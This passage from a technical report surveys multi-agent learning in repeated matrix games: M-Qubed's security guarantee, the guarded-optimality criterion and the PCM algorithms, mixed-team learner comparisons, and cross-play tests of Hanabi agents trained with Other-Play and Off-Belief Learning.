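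Finally, M-Qubed starts with optimistic Q-values, set as though every future round will give the highest payoff in the table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 5 and the initial Q-value is 5/0.05 = 100. Any payoff below 5 then lowers the estimate. The first mutual defection lowers it by 0.4, the first mutual cooperation by 0.2, and the first cooperation with a defector by 0.5. The agent tries different actions as their estimates fall, and mutual cooperation lasts longer than mutual defection because its estimate falls more slowly. Defecting against a cooperator doesn't lower the defector's estimate, but the cooperator soon stops cooperating.

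If the agent has not recently visited the state with the highest Q-value, it also acts at random with a small probability, which starts at 4% and shrinks towards zero.

### The proof of security

Crandall and Goodrich prove that M-Qubed's long-run average payoff is at least its security value in every repeated matrix game, whatever its co-players do. They consider the worst opponent possible, a "seer" that knows M-Qubed's strategy in every round but not how its random choices will turn out. The agent's loss in a round is $m - r$, and the proof shows that the average loss cannot stay above zero. It considers where the score $\beta'$ can be:

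- If $\beta'$ stays at or below 0, the agent always uses the Q-value rule. Each point lost raises the score by $\lambda$, so the opponent can win only a limited number of points before the score passes 0.
- If $\beta'$ stays at or above 1, the agent always uses the average-payoff rule, which switches to the security strategy whenever the average is too low.
- If $\beta'$ is between 0 and 1 and the agent's average is below $m$, only the Q-value rule can lose points on average. Those losses make the agent more cautious, so they are limited too.

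An opponent might still try to push the score back and forth across 0 or 1 and gain a little each time. A lemma about random walks implies that these crossings become rarer over time, so their effect on the average disappears. The 2005 paper states the lemma without proof, but Crandall's dissertation proves it.

The guarantee applies only to the average payoff in the limit, so it doesn't protect earlier gains. Suppose M-Qubed earns 3 per round for 1,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is 2,000 more in total than its security value would give. An opponent could then take back all of that surplus, and the guarantee would still hold.

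Crandall and Goodrich (2005) also tested several learners against a seer in Matching Pennies. The seer exploited an ordinary Q-learner indefinitely and could gain something from a version of M-Qubed that used only the Q-value rule. The full M-Qubed algorithm learned to play its security strategy.

### The evidence for cooperation

There is no comparable proof for compromise and cooperation. The 2005 paper's evidence comes from experiments in which two learners using the same algorithm played each other, with results averaged over 50 trials. The algorithms used for comparison were WoLF-PHC and two Q-learners, one that gradually stopped exploring and one that kept choosing actions at random 10% of the time.

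| Game | Two M-Qubed learners | Two learners of a rival type |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate, 3 each | Lower average payoffs |
| Chicken | Both yield, 3 each | Lower average payoffs |
| Shapley's game | Take turns, 1/2 each | Slightly less, usually without settling |
| Stag Hunt | Both take the risk, 4 each | Usually both play safe, 2 each |

Crandall reports that M-Qubed reached full cooperation in 48 of 50 trials of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of the other two, the players took turns defecting and averaged 2.5 each. In the second, they alternated between mutual cooperation and one player's defection, averaging 4 and 1.5. Both players still earned more than their security value of 1, so even this unequal result passes the test. Crandall also tested M-Qubed in a three-player social dilemma, where it cooperated in almost all trials.

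M-Qubed failed in a very simple game. Two players each choose whether to claim a prize of 1, and a player gets it only by claiming it alone. They could average 0.5 each by taking turns. In most runs, however, one player always claimed the prize and the other chose at random, so the first averaged about 0.5 and the second about 0. When Crandall let the learners remember two or three rounds instead of one, they usually took turns.

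The two learners in these experiments start without shared training, but they have the same optimism, the same memory and, in most experiments, the same settings. Crandall found that when two M-Qubed players had different learning rates, the slower learner sometimes earned significantly more.

M-Qubed performed worse with other algorithms than with a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it usually earned more than its security value with the two Q-learners and WoLF-PHC, but it did not always reach mutual cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, it ended up playing safe in nearly all trials with each of them, so it earned about 2, compared with the 4 it reliably earned with a copy of itself.

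Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that M-Qubed lacks the compromise/cooperate property with many other learners. They also warn that a more sophisticated agent can bully it. In Chicken, for instance, a player who always stands firm could make yielding M-Qubed's best option. M-Qubed would then get 2 and the bully 3.5. The security property doesn't prevent this, because 2 is M-Qubed's security value.

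### What changed in 2011

Crandall and Goodrich (2011) returned to these problems in a journal paper, *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*. They kept the security property and replaced the other property with coordination in games of common interest and cooperation in games of conflicting interest.

They also set a higher standard, the Nash bargaining solution. This is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their security values. With all payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player's level of compromise is

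$$\ell = \frac{\text{average payoff} - \text{security value} + 1}{\text{bargaining payoff} - \text{security value} + 1}$$

In the rescaled Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff is 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, which is also the security value. Mutual cooperation therefore scores 1 and mutual defection scores 1/1.4, or about 0.71. A learner now has to score close to 1 to pass, so a payoff barely above the security value is no longer enough.

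The new M-Qubed has a fixed limit on its total losses, measured as its shortfall from the security value. Once it reaches the limit, it plays the security strategy for the rest of the game. This makes the proof much simpler, because the agent either stays below the limit or reaches it and then has no further expected losses, so its average loss shrinks to zero in both cases. However, unlucky early exploration could lock the agent into its security strategy, even against a fixed opponent it could have beaten. Against a seer in Rock-Paper-Scissors, M-Qubed's payoff took about 3,500 rounds to reach the security value.

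In self-play, M-Qubed scored close to 1 in nine of ten selected games. The exception was the prize game, where a longer memory again helped. Removing the optimistic starting values reduced M-Qubed's performance the most.

The more informative addition is a tournament with 16 other learning algorithms. Each algorithm played every other algorithm and a copy of itself in 12 games, for 300,000 rounds per pairing. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616, narrowly ahead of Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, with 0.600. The tournament provides much better evidence about unfamiliar partners than the 2005 experiments did, because the other algorithms came from several schools of thought.

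But ranking first did not always mean cooperating. M-Qubed won the Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with an average of 0.301, much closer to the 0.2 for mutual defection than to the 0.6 for mutual cooperation. If it earned 0.6 with its own copy, it averaged about 0.28 with the other 16. It came tenth in Battle of the Sexes and eleventh in a similar coordination game. The players prefer different outcomes in both games, and the algorithms that did well kept playing the action for the outcome they preferred.

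Crandall and Goodrich also simulated populations in which the more successful algorithms became more common. In randomly generated constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, M-Qubed did well at first but had almost disappeared after 1,000 generations. It had gained from algorithms that were easy to exploit. Once those had died out, it kept losing small amounts to the more careful ones because it was open to compromise, which is impossible in these games.

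Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, confirmed that M-Qubed is a strong all-round learner. In their all-against-all tournaments, it was among the best algorithms on general-sum games, but an algorithm called Exp3 did best on purely cooperative and zero-sum games. In Crandall and Goodrich's tournaments of random games, Exp3 had finished eleventh on common-interest games and eighth on constant-sum games, and M-Qubed had come first on both. The disagreement suggests that such rankings depend heavily on which other algorithms take part and how the tester sets up the games. It doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, because the tournaments differed in their design.

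## The criterion of Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007)

Crandall and Goodrich proved that M-Qubed is secure but could not prove that it cooperates. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, published online in 2006 and in print in 2007) proposed a standard that an algorithm can provably meet in full. The designer names a class of co-players in advance. The learner must then do as well as possible against that class, reach an efficient outcome with copies of itself, and earn at least its security value against everyone else.

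The setting is again a repeated matrix game in which the players see each other's actions. Unlike M-Qubed, the learner is also given the full payoff table, including the other players' payoffs, but not their strategies. In this literature, a stationary strategy chooses actions with the same probabilities in every round, whatever has happened before.

### The criteria they rejected

In 2002, Bowling and Veloso proposed that a learner should be rational and convergent. A rational learner settles on a best response in the single-round game whenever its co-players settle on stationary strategies. A convergent learner always settles on a stationary strategy. No learner can guarantee both properties against every co-player, so Bowling and Veloso required convergence only when all players use the same algorithm. If that algorithm meets both requirements, the players reach a Nash equilibrium of the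 single-round game.

Powers and colleagues object that this standard does not cover most situations. If one co-player keeps changing its strategy, or if a stationary player joins a group of learners, the standard guarantees nothing, and a clever opponent may be able to exploit the learner.

They also doubt that a learner should want to settle on a stationary strategy. Their examples are the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, with payoffs from an earlier paper of 2005 by Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*:

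| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Chicken | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Yield | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any stationary co-player. A learner that considers only stationary co-players will therefore always defect. Against Tit-for-Tat, which opens by cooperating, this learner gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round.

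In Chicken, two players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. If they both use the same stationary strategy, daring with probability $p$ in every round, each averages $2 + p - 3p^2$, which is at most about 2.08.

The game theorists Fudenberg and Levine proposed in 1995 that a learner should be safe and consistent. A safe learner earns at least its security value. A consistent learner does at least as well as the best response to its opponent's observed action frequencies, provided the opponent draws its actions from a fixed distribution. Their stronger version, universal consistency, requires this against any opponent.

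An equivalent requirement is that the learner have no regret in the long run. Suppose the learner plays $a_t$ in round $t$ and its co-player plays $b_t$. The learner's regret for not having always played some action $a$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t)\big]$$

This calculation goes wrong with Tit-for-Tat because it holds the co-player's actions fixed, although Tit-for-Tat would have responded to a change. A player who cooperates for 100 rounds earns 300. Tit-for-Tat also cooperated in every round, and constant defection against those same actions would have earned 400, so the cooperator has a regret of 100. A player who always defects earns only 103 but has no regret, because Tit-for-Tat defected in 99 of the rounds and constant cooperation against those same actions would have earned 3.

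Powers and colleagues trace the problem to the large populations that game theorists had in mind, where one player's choices hardly affect how the others behave later. They mention early work on richer kinds of regret, which compare the learner with whole strategies instead of single actions. However, they want a criterion that sets a level of payoff and leaves the learner free to reach it in any way.

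### The two-player criterion

The designer begins by choosing a target set, the class of co-players that the learner should handle especially well. In a two-player game, the learner must then meet three requirements:

- **Targeted optimality:** if the co-player belongs to the target set, the learner's average payoff is at least $V_{BR} - \varepsilon$, where $V_{BR}$ is the expected average payoff of a best response to that co-player.
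- **Auto-compatibility:** if the co-player uses the same algorithm, their average payoffs are Pareto efficient.
- **Safety:** against any co-player, the learner's average payoff is at least $SV - \varepsilon$, where $SV$ is its security value.

In the full definition, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ above zero, there must be some length of initial exploration after which the learner succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The efficiency requirement has the same tolerance $\varepsilon$.

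Suppose the target set includes Tit-for-Tat and the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The learner must average at least $3 - \varepsilon$ with Tit-for-Tat and at least $1 - \varepsilon$ with any opponent. Mutual defection with a copy of itself does not meet the criterion, because mutual cooperation gives both players more.

The equilibrium strategy in Rock-Paper-Scissors is perfectly safe, but Shoham and colleagues note that equilibrium players never win the game's international championships, one of which drew 495 entrants in 2005. If the target set includes stationary players, a learner that meets the criterion must exploit an opponent who always throws rock and win nearly every round.

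The earlier criterion of Powers and Shoham had the same three parts but required less in self-play. A learner only had to match its lowest payoff among the Nash equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for every player. The only equilibrium of the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, so two copies that always defect would pass. The 2007 criterion rules this out. It also drops the requirement that the exploration period grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the game, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. Dropping this requirement matters for co-players with memory, as explained below.

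Auto-compatibility does not require a fair outcome. In Chicken, two copies that take turns daring average 2.5 each, which is efficient. It is also efficient for one copy to always dare and get 4 while the other always yields and gets 1, its security value.

### Why the learner needs a target set and time to explore

A stronger criterion, requiring a best response to every possible co-player, would be impossible to meet because a co-player's strategy can specify a different action for every history of the game. The learner sees each full history only once, and such a co-player's past actions may not help predict its future ones. The designer therefore has to guess which co-players are likely and accept the security value against the rest.

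Even a very small target set can be too demanding if the learner's first moves count, which was also a problem for Crandall and Goodrich's influence requirement. Powers, Shoham and Vu give an example with two possible co-players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both start by cooperating, but one, the "grim trigger", defects forever once the learner defects, and the other defects forever once the learner *cooperates*. The best response earns 3 per round with the first and 4 with the second, but a learner that opens with the wrong action can never average more than 1 per round afterwards.

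The criterion deals with this by measuring the learner against the best it can do after the initial exploration. A learner that provokes the grim trigger while exploring and then earns 1 forever still passes. This makes the criterion achievable, but it does not penalize irreversible mistakes, which may matter most in practice. Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, deal with the same problem by leaving grim-trigger co-players out of the target class. Neither approach guarantees that the learner will maintain cooperation with a partner who never forgives a defection.

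### Guarded optimality for any number of players

With more than two players, the co-players may be of different types. Guarded optimality, the general form of the criterion, divides the players into three groups: designed players, who use the algorithm; target players, who use strategies from the target set; and unconstrained players, who may do anything. Unconstrained players may coordinate their random choices in secret, while designed players must randomise independently.

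A set of payoffs for the designed players is enforceable if it gives each of them at least its security value, given how the target players behave, and if the designed players have a joint strategy that guarantees those payoffs whatever the unconstrained players do. An algorithm is guardedly optimal if, after the exploration period, no enforceable set of payoffs improves on the payoffs they actually get by more than $\varepsilon$, however the players are divided into the three groups.

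A majority game shows why guarded optimality requires more than individual safety. Three players each choose A or B, and everyone in the majority gets 1. If two players conspire against the third, the third can guarantee itself only 0.5 on average, by tossing a coin. But two designed players who both choose A get 1 each whatever the third does, so guarded optimality requires them to earn nearly 1 each. A single designed player must also earn nearly 1 if one of the others is a target player who always chooses A, because choosing A too guarantees a majority.

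For two players, this definition reduces to the three requirements given earlier. The learner's co-player is a target player, another designed player or an unconstrained one.

### Why safe learners cannot be in equilibrium in Chicken

Brafman and Tennenholtz had proposed requiring a learning equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to a different learning algorithm while the others keep theirs. Powers, Shoham and Vu considered adding this requirement to their criterion but found that it conflicts with safety.

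Their argument uses Chicken. A player facing someone who always dares gets 1 by yielding and 0 by daring, and its security value is 1. A safe learner must therefore yield in nearly every round, at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of them. The player who always dares then averages at least $4(1 - \varepsilon)$. When two copies of the safe algorithm play each other, their payoffs add up to at most 5 per round, so at least one of them averages 2.5 or less and would gain by switching to always daring.

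To deter a bully, a learner would have to keep daring and accept a payoff of 0 until the bully gave way. If the bully never does, the learner earns less than its security value. A designer must therefore choose between a learner that can always protect its minimum payoff and one that can credibly punish. In this game, a safe learner is guaranteed the 1 but not the 2.5 from taking turns, so it can be bullied just as M-Qubed can.

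Powers, Shoham and Vu don't regard this kind of vulnerability as a serious defect. They argue that when cooperation is possible, someone who knows how the algorithm works may use that knowledge to coordinate with it, and that in more adversarial games the security value still limits the damage. The Chicken example suggests this is too optimistic, since such a person does best there by bullying the algorithm.

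### How PCM(S) works

Powers, Shoham and Vu designed PCM(S) (Partition, Coordinate and Monitor) to show that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Its target set is stationary players. The algorithm has four stages, though it may not use all of them in a given game.

In the signal stage, every PCM(S) player repeats one action for a fixed number of rounds, then another for the same number. Each player compares how often the others chose each action recently with how often they chose it over the whole stage. For another PCM(S) player, the two frequencies differ by exactly one half, because it used the second action in all the recent rounds but in only half of the total. A stationary player's frequencies should be nearly the same. With two players, two actions and a threshold of 0.4, the proof's formula gives 73 rounds per action for 95% confidence, so this stage can be quite short.

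**Learn.** If all the other players look stationary, the player estimates their action probabilities from observed frequencies and plays a best response as long as they stay stationary.

**Coordinate.** Otherwise it provisionally treats every non-stationary player as a partner. It replaces the stationary players with their average behaviour, which leaves a smaller game among the rest, and looks for the joint strategy that solves

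$$\max_{\pi_X} \min_{\pi_Z} \sum_{i \in X} V_i(\pi_X, \pi_Z)$$

where $X$ is the group of partners, $Z$ is the group of unconstrained players and $V_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff. Each partner must still get at least its security value. The solution is a cycle of strategies that the partners repeat. Several cycles may be equally good, so each player occasionally switches to the one that the largest group is already using.

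**Secure.** The player keeps checking the payoffs against what the cycle should produce. If they fall short, it works out which players could be responsible, stops treating them as partners and coordinates again with the others. If no partners remain, it plays its security strategy.

Powers and colleagues prove that PCM(S) is guardedly optimal, with an exploration period polynomial in the numbers of players and actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The worst-case computation per round is exponential, but in a four-player game with three actions each, PCM(S) played 200,000 rounds in less than a second.

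Its target set excludes Tit-for-Tat, which reacts to what others do. A second algorithm, PCM(A), therefore targets players whose actions depend only on the last $k$ rounds. It counts what each co-player did after every possible $k$-round history and computes a best response.

The exploration period has to be much longer. With $n$ players and $M$ actions each, there are $M^{nk}$ histories of length $k$. For two players with two actions each, this is 4 histories if $k = 1$ and 1,024 if $k = 5$. The learner has to observe each history many times, and it may need a long sequence of moves to reach some of them. In the worst case, the exploration period is exponential in the number of histories, so PCM(A) would not have met a criterion with a polynomial time limit.

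Chakraborty and Stone later reduced this burden. Their algorithm estimates how many rounds its co-player remembers and explores only histories of that length, so it explores 4 histories when the co-player remembers one round, even if the designer allowed for 5 rounds. After publication they found a flaw in their safety guarantee. The algorithm could mistake an arbitrary opponent for one with a short memory, settle on a response to that model and earn less than its security value. They fixed this by having the algorithm check its average payoff at intervals and switch to its security strategy when the average is too low.

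### The GAMUT tournaments

Powers and his co-authors regarded their formal criteria as a minimum. They also tested their algorithms extensively on games from GAMUT, a collection of generators for 34 classes of matrix games, along with many variants.

In the 2005 tournament, each algorithm played two-player games against every other algorithm and a copy of itself. Each game lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. The entrants were six existing learners, four fixed strategies and the new algorithm, MetaStrategy, which was a simpler forerunner of PCM. One of the fixed strategies, BullyMixed, commits to the strategy that earns it the most when its co-player plays the best response to it.

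MetaStrategy earned the most against every type of co-player except itself. When each algorithm played a copy of itself, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, a learner that sometimes found outcomes with a high total payoff that MetaStrategy did not consider. But MetaStrategy always yielded to BullyMixed, so in games like Chicken it gave up the better outcome. The tournament thus produced the bullying that the learning-equilibrium argument predicts.

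The later experiments tested PCM(S) with three and four players. The other entrants were eight learners, including Q-learning, WoLF-PHC, GIGA-WoLF and smooth fictitious play, along with random stationary strategies, the security strategy and strategies that react to the previous round. When all players used the same algorithm, the average payoffs were:

| Algorithm | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
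|---|---|---|---|
| PCM(S) | 0.496 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
| Q-learning | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.292 |
| GIGA-WoLF | 0.374 | 0.411 | 0.255 |
| Smooth fictitious play | 0.118 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
| Security strategy | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.023 |

PCM(S) leads Q-learning by 0.096 with two players and by 0.219 with four, and the security strategy comes last. Powers and colleagues explain that larger groups are less likely to find a good joint outcome by chance, which makes explicit signalling more valuable.

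The results with other algorithms depended heavily on how many copies of PCM(S) were present. Two PCM(S) players facing two players of another type earned the highest payoff, or close to it, in every game shown. Their advantage was greater when they faced only one other player. A single PCM(S) player facing two identical learners did worse. It had no partner that recognized its signals and often fell back on its security strategy, although it still earned high payoffs in several games where cooperation was possible. Replacing the security strategy with GIGA, a learner with the same guarantee, produced only moderate gains.

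Averaged over all the four-player games and opponents, PCM(S) scored 0.272 after 200,000 rounds and GIGA-WoLF scored 0.230. That lead of 0.042 is much smaller than the 0.304 in the table above. If both figures come from the same set of games, most of PCM(S)'s advantage comes from playing with copies of itself. PCM(S) scored almost as much, 0.259, in games of only 5,000 rounds.

TPCM(A), which adds a teaching stage to PCM(A), performed best in two-player games. TPCM(A) uses a version of Godfather, a strategy by Littman and Stone that selects an outcome that is good for itself and gives co-players at least their security value. It then plays its part of that outcome and punishes the co-player for any deviation. TPCM(A) had the highest average payoff in nearly every game and did better than PCM(A) against co-players outside the target set.

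A high payoff of this kind does not always mean good cooperation. TPCM(A) may choose a mixed strategy, as long as the co-player's expected payoff from complying is above its security value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it could require the co-player to always cooperate while cooperating only slightly more than a third of the time itself. A co-player that complied would average just over 1, and TPCM(A) would average almost 3.67. If an evaluation recorded only TPCM(A)'s payoff, this outcome would score higher than mutual cooperation.

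Designers who test their own algorithms also choose the algorithms they compete against. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* says that the 2005 tournament included a wider variety of algorithms than any earlier experiment, but that most such experiments aimed to promote a new algorithm. In its own larger test, which included MetaStrategy, plain Q-learning earned more than many newer, more complicated algorithms. Q-learning doesn't model its co-players, so sophisticated reasoning about them does not guarantee a better payoff.

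### How well the criterion fits present practice

The three requirements resemble the three evaluations in this report, but only safety closely matches one of them, the worst-case evaluation. Safety must hold against every possible opponent strategy.

Auto-compatibility lies somewhere between a self-play score and a cross-play score. It is more demanding than testing a team from a single training run, because it concerns separate learners that have not trained together. But the learners share an algorithm, which can include a prearranged signal and rule for choosing between equally good outcomes. Two deep reinforcement learning agents trained from different seeds also share an algorithm, but their policies normally contain no such protocol, and once frozen they can't spend thousands of rounds working out a joint plan.

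The criterion guarantees very little about cooperation with an agent of a different design. Suppose PCM(S) plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with M-Qubed. Because M-Qubed is not stationary and is not programmed with the signals, the criterion requires PCM(S) to earn only its security value of 1. The two might still cooperate, but PCM(S) would also meet the criterion if they defected forever, even though each cooperates with copies of itself. The closest tournament result is for a single PCM(S) player among two learners of another type, the setting in which it did worst.

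Adding the other agent to the target set does not necessarily help. Targeted optimality concerns only the learner's own payoff, so against a co-player who always cooperates, the learner has to defect, getting 4 and leaving its co-player with 0. In mixed-motive games, targeted optimality can therefore reward the exploitation that an evaluation of cooperation has to rule out.

The other large difference is the exploration period. A learner that meets the criterion may do badly for thousands of rounds first, whereas many modern tests score a frozen policy from its first move with an unfamiliar co-player. In the example with the grim trigger and its opposite, the class has only two members, yet no agent scored this way can respond optimally to both. Its score therefore depends on how the tester weights the co-players.

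### Learners in mixed teams

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, studied the case that auto-compatibility leaves out, in which agents with different learning algorithms must work together while all of them adapt. They note that researchers had mostly evaluated learning algorithms in groups of identical agents. Algorithms designed for unfamiliar teammates had mostly been tested with teammates whose behaviour was fixed.

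They tested five algorithms. JAL estimates how often its co-players choose each action and responds to those estimates. CJAL does the same but estimates the frequencies separately for each of its own actions. WoLF-PHC gradually shifts towards actions with higher payoffs, RegMat is designed to minimise regret, and NashQ learns the payoffs and then plays an equilibrium strategy whatever the others do.

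The two-player part covered all 78 structurally different games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties. In 21 of them both players prefer the same outcome, and in the other 57 they don't. Each pair of algorithms played each game 50 times for 100,000 rounds. A third part used 500 random games with three players. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy scored the last 20% of each play, and these are their averages over the three parts:

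| Algorithm | Payoff, as % of maximum | Plays ending in equilibrium | Pareto-efficient plays | Plays with near-maximum total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAL | 82.5 | 90% | 82.7% | 72.0% |
| CJAL | 82.6 | 86.9% | 84.6% | 73.1% |
| WoLF-PHC | 82.1 | 91.0% | 80.1% | 70.2% |
| RegMat | 81.7 | 91.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% |
| NashQ | 82.6 | 88.6% | 83.5% | 71.4% |

No algorithm was best on every measure. The payoffs differ by less than one percentage point, but CJAL reached efficient outcomes most often and equilibria least often. It therefore ranks last if the test is equilibrium, as in Bowling and Veloso, and first if the test is Pareto efficiency, as in auto-compatibility. RegMat, the algorithm built to avoid regret, reached equilibrium most often and had the lowest payoff. This fits the objection to no-regret learning, but the difference in payoff is too small to be strong evidence.

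Albrecht and Ramamoorthy conclude that the right choice depends on the task. They favour measuring fairness when robots should all use similar amounts of energy, and a strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff when an agent trades with others that might try to deceive it.

The averages also don't show how much harder cooperation became when the players' interests differed. In the 21 games where both players wanted the same outcome, every algorithm came close to the maximum total payoff in at least 94% of plays. All five did so in about 70% of plays in the 57 conflict games, and in below 50% in the three-player games. The reported results appear to combine teams of identical learners with mixed ones, so the effect of unfamiliar algorithms can't be separated from the difficulty of the games themselves.

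## Testing teamwork with unfamiliar partners

A cross-play matrix directly shows how much worse a team performs when its members have not trained together. It is easiest to read in common-payoff games, where a single number measures the whole team's performance.

### The cross-play matrix

To build the matrix, a researcher pairs every first-player policy with every second-player policy from several training runs and records the average payoffs. Here is an invented example with three runs:

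| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Player 1 from run 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Player 1 from run 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The self-play scores on the diagonal have a mean of $\bar D = 10$, and the other six entries have a mean of $\bar O = 24/6 = 4$. Lanctot and colleagues call this table a joint-policy correlation matrix and summarise it by the average proportional loss:

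$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D} = \frac{10 - 4}{10} = 0.6$$

On average, these agents lose 60% of their payoff when their partner comes from another run.

The whole matrix is worth publishing because the average may not match any pair's score. Here the average is 4, but no pair scores 4. Runs 1 and 2 score well together, and run 3 scores badly with both. Run 3 also has the highest self-play score, so a researcher who used that score to choose a single run would choose the worst partner.

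The proportional loss also depends on where the payoff scale starts. If every payoff were 10 points higher, the agents would behave in the same way, but the means would be 20 and 14 and the loss would be 30%. The formula therefore makes sense only when a payoff of zero has a concrete meaning, such as no soups delivered. Readers also need both means as well as the ratio because a small loss doesn't always indicate good teamwork. Agents that act at random, for example, score no worse with strangers than with familiar partners.

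Lanctot and colleagues measured the loss in three games on a grid, each with two players who could see only part of the map:

| Game and map | Self-play mean | Cross-play mean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

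(The means for small3 actually imply a loss of 60.7%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.)

The large losses all come from laser tag, which is not a common-payoff game. A player scores by hitting the other player twice with a beam of light, and the matrix adds the two players' scores. The drop therefore means that separately trained players tagged each other less often in total, which is not obviously a failure of teamwork. In gathering, each player collects apples for itself. Only pathfind gives both players the same reward, when both have reached their destinations, and its loss is 2.2%. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that gathering and pathfind hardly require coordination. Their results clearly show that agents can overfit to the other player in training, but they are weak evidence about teams.

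Training agents against a mixture of earlier policies instead of a single co-player reduced their self-play score on the small4 map from 20.15 to 18.72 but raised their cross-play score from 5.71 to 15.90. The more adaptable agents would have ranked lower if only self-play had been measured.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

Much better evidence about teams comes from Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The team tries to play cards one to five in order in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. The game ends early after three misplayed cards.

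Hu and colleagues started from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They trained 12 two-player models with each of four variants, using four network designs and three seeds, and played 10,000 games with each pairing. The losses in the last column follow from their means:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
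| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The four methods score within 0.16 points of each other in self-play but almost 20 points apart in cross-play. The auxiliary task trains the agent to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard, which encourages it to rely on facts about the cards.

Plain SAD fails because its agents use hints as a private code. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The colours are interchangeable under the rules, so each run can settle on a different code.

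Other-Play prevents this by changing the training objective. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest payoff $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged and $\phi$ is one of them, drawn at random. In Hanabi, this means shuffling the colours separately for each agent in every training episode. A code based on blue stops working, because one agent's blue may be the other's red. In the lever game described earlier, the same objective leads agents to the one lever that pays 0.9.

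Other-Play requires the designer to know the relabellings in advance, and it removes only the codes that depend on them. An agent can still use *any* colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and one of the SAD models with Other-Play did so. Removing the worst of the 12 models raised the cross-play score of SAD with Other-Play from 15.32 to 18.28.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without any information about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They misplayed three cards in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Different people played the same shuffled decks with the two agents. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three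 and equally well on two.

The self-play agent in this test had done well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. That score gave little indication that it would get only 9.15 with people. The best Other-Play variant had averaged 22.07 with partners that also differed in network design. The two cross-play scores aren't strictly comparable, but Other-Play's lead was only about one point in cross-play and more than six points with people.

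*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) found a similar mismatch in three-player Hanabi. Its basic agent, OBL level 1, uses no conventions at all. The researchers tested it with other training runs and with Clone Bot, which imitates human players:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

OBL level 1 scores almost as well with agents from other training runs (cross-play) as it does in self-play, and it beats Other-Play in cross-play by about three points. With Clone Bot, its lead is less than one point, and both methods score far lower than in cross-play. Agents trained by the same method can therefore be almost perfectly compatible with each other but still be mediocre partners for other agents.

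### Are other seeds enough?

Later work made high scores between seeds much easier to get. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, studied a common setting called the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. They illustrate the effect with a game in which each player picks one of three actions:

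| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

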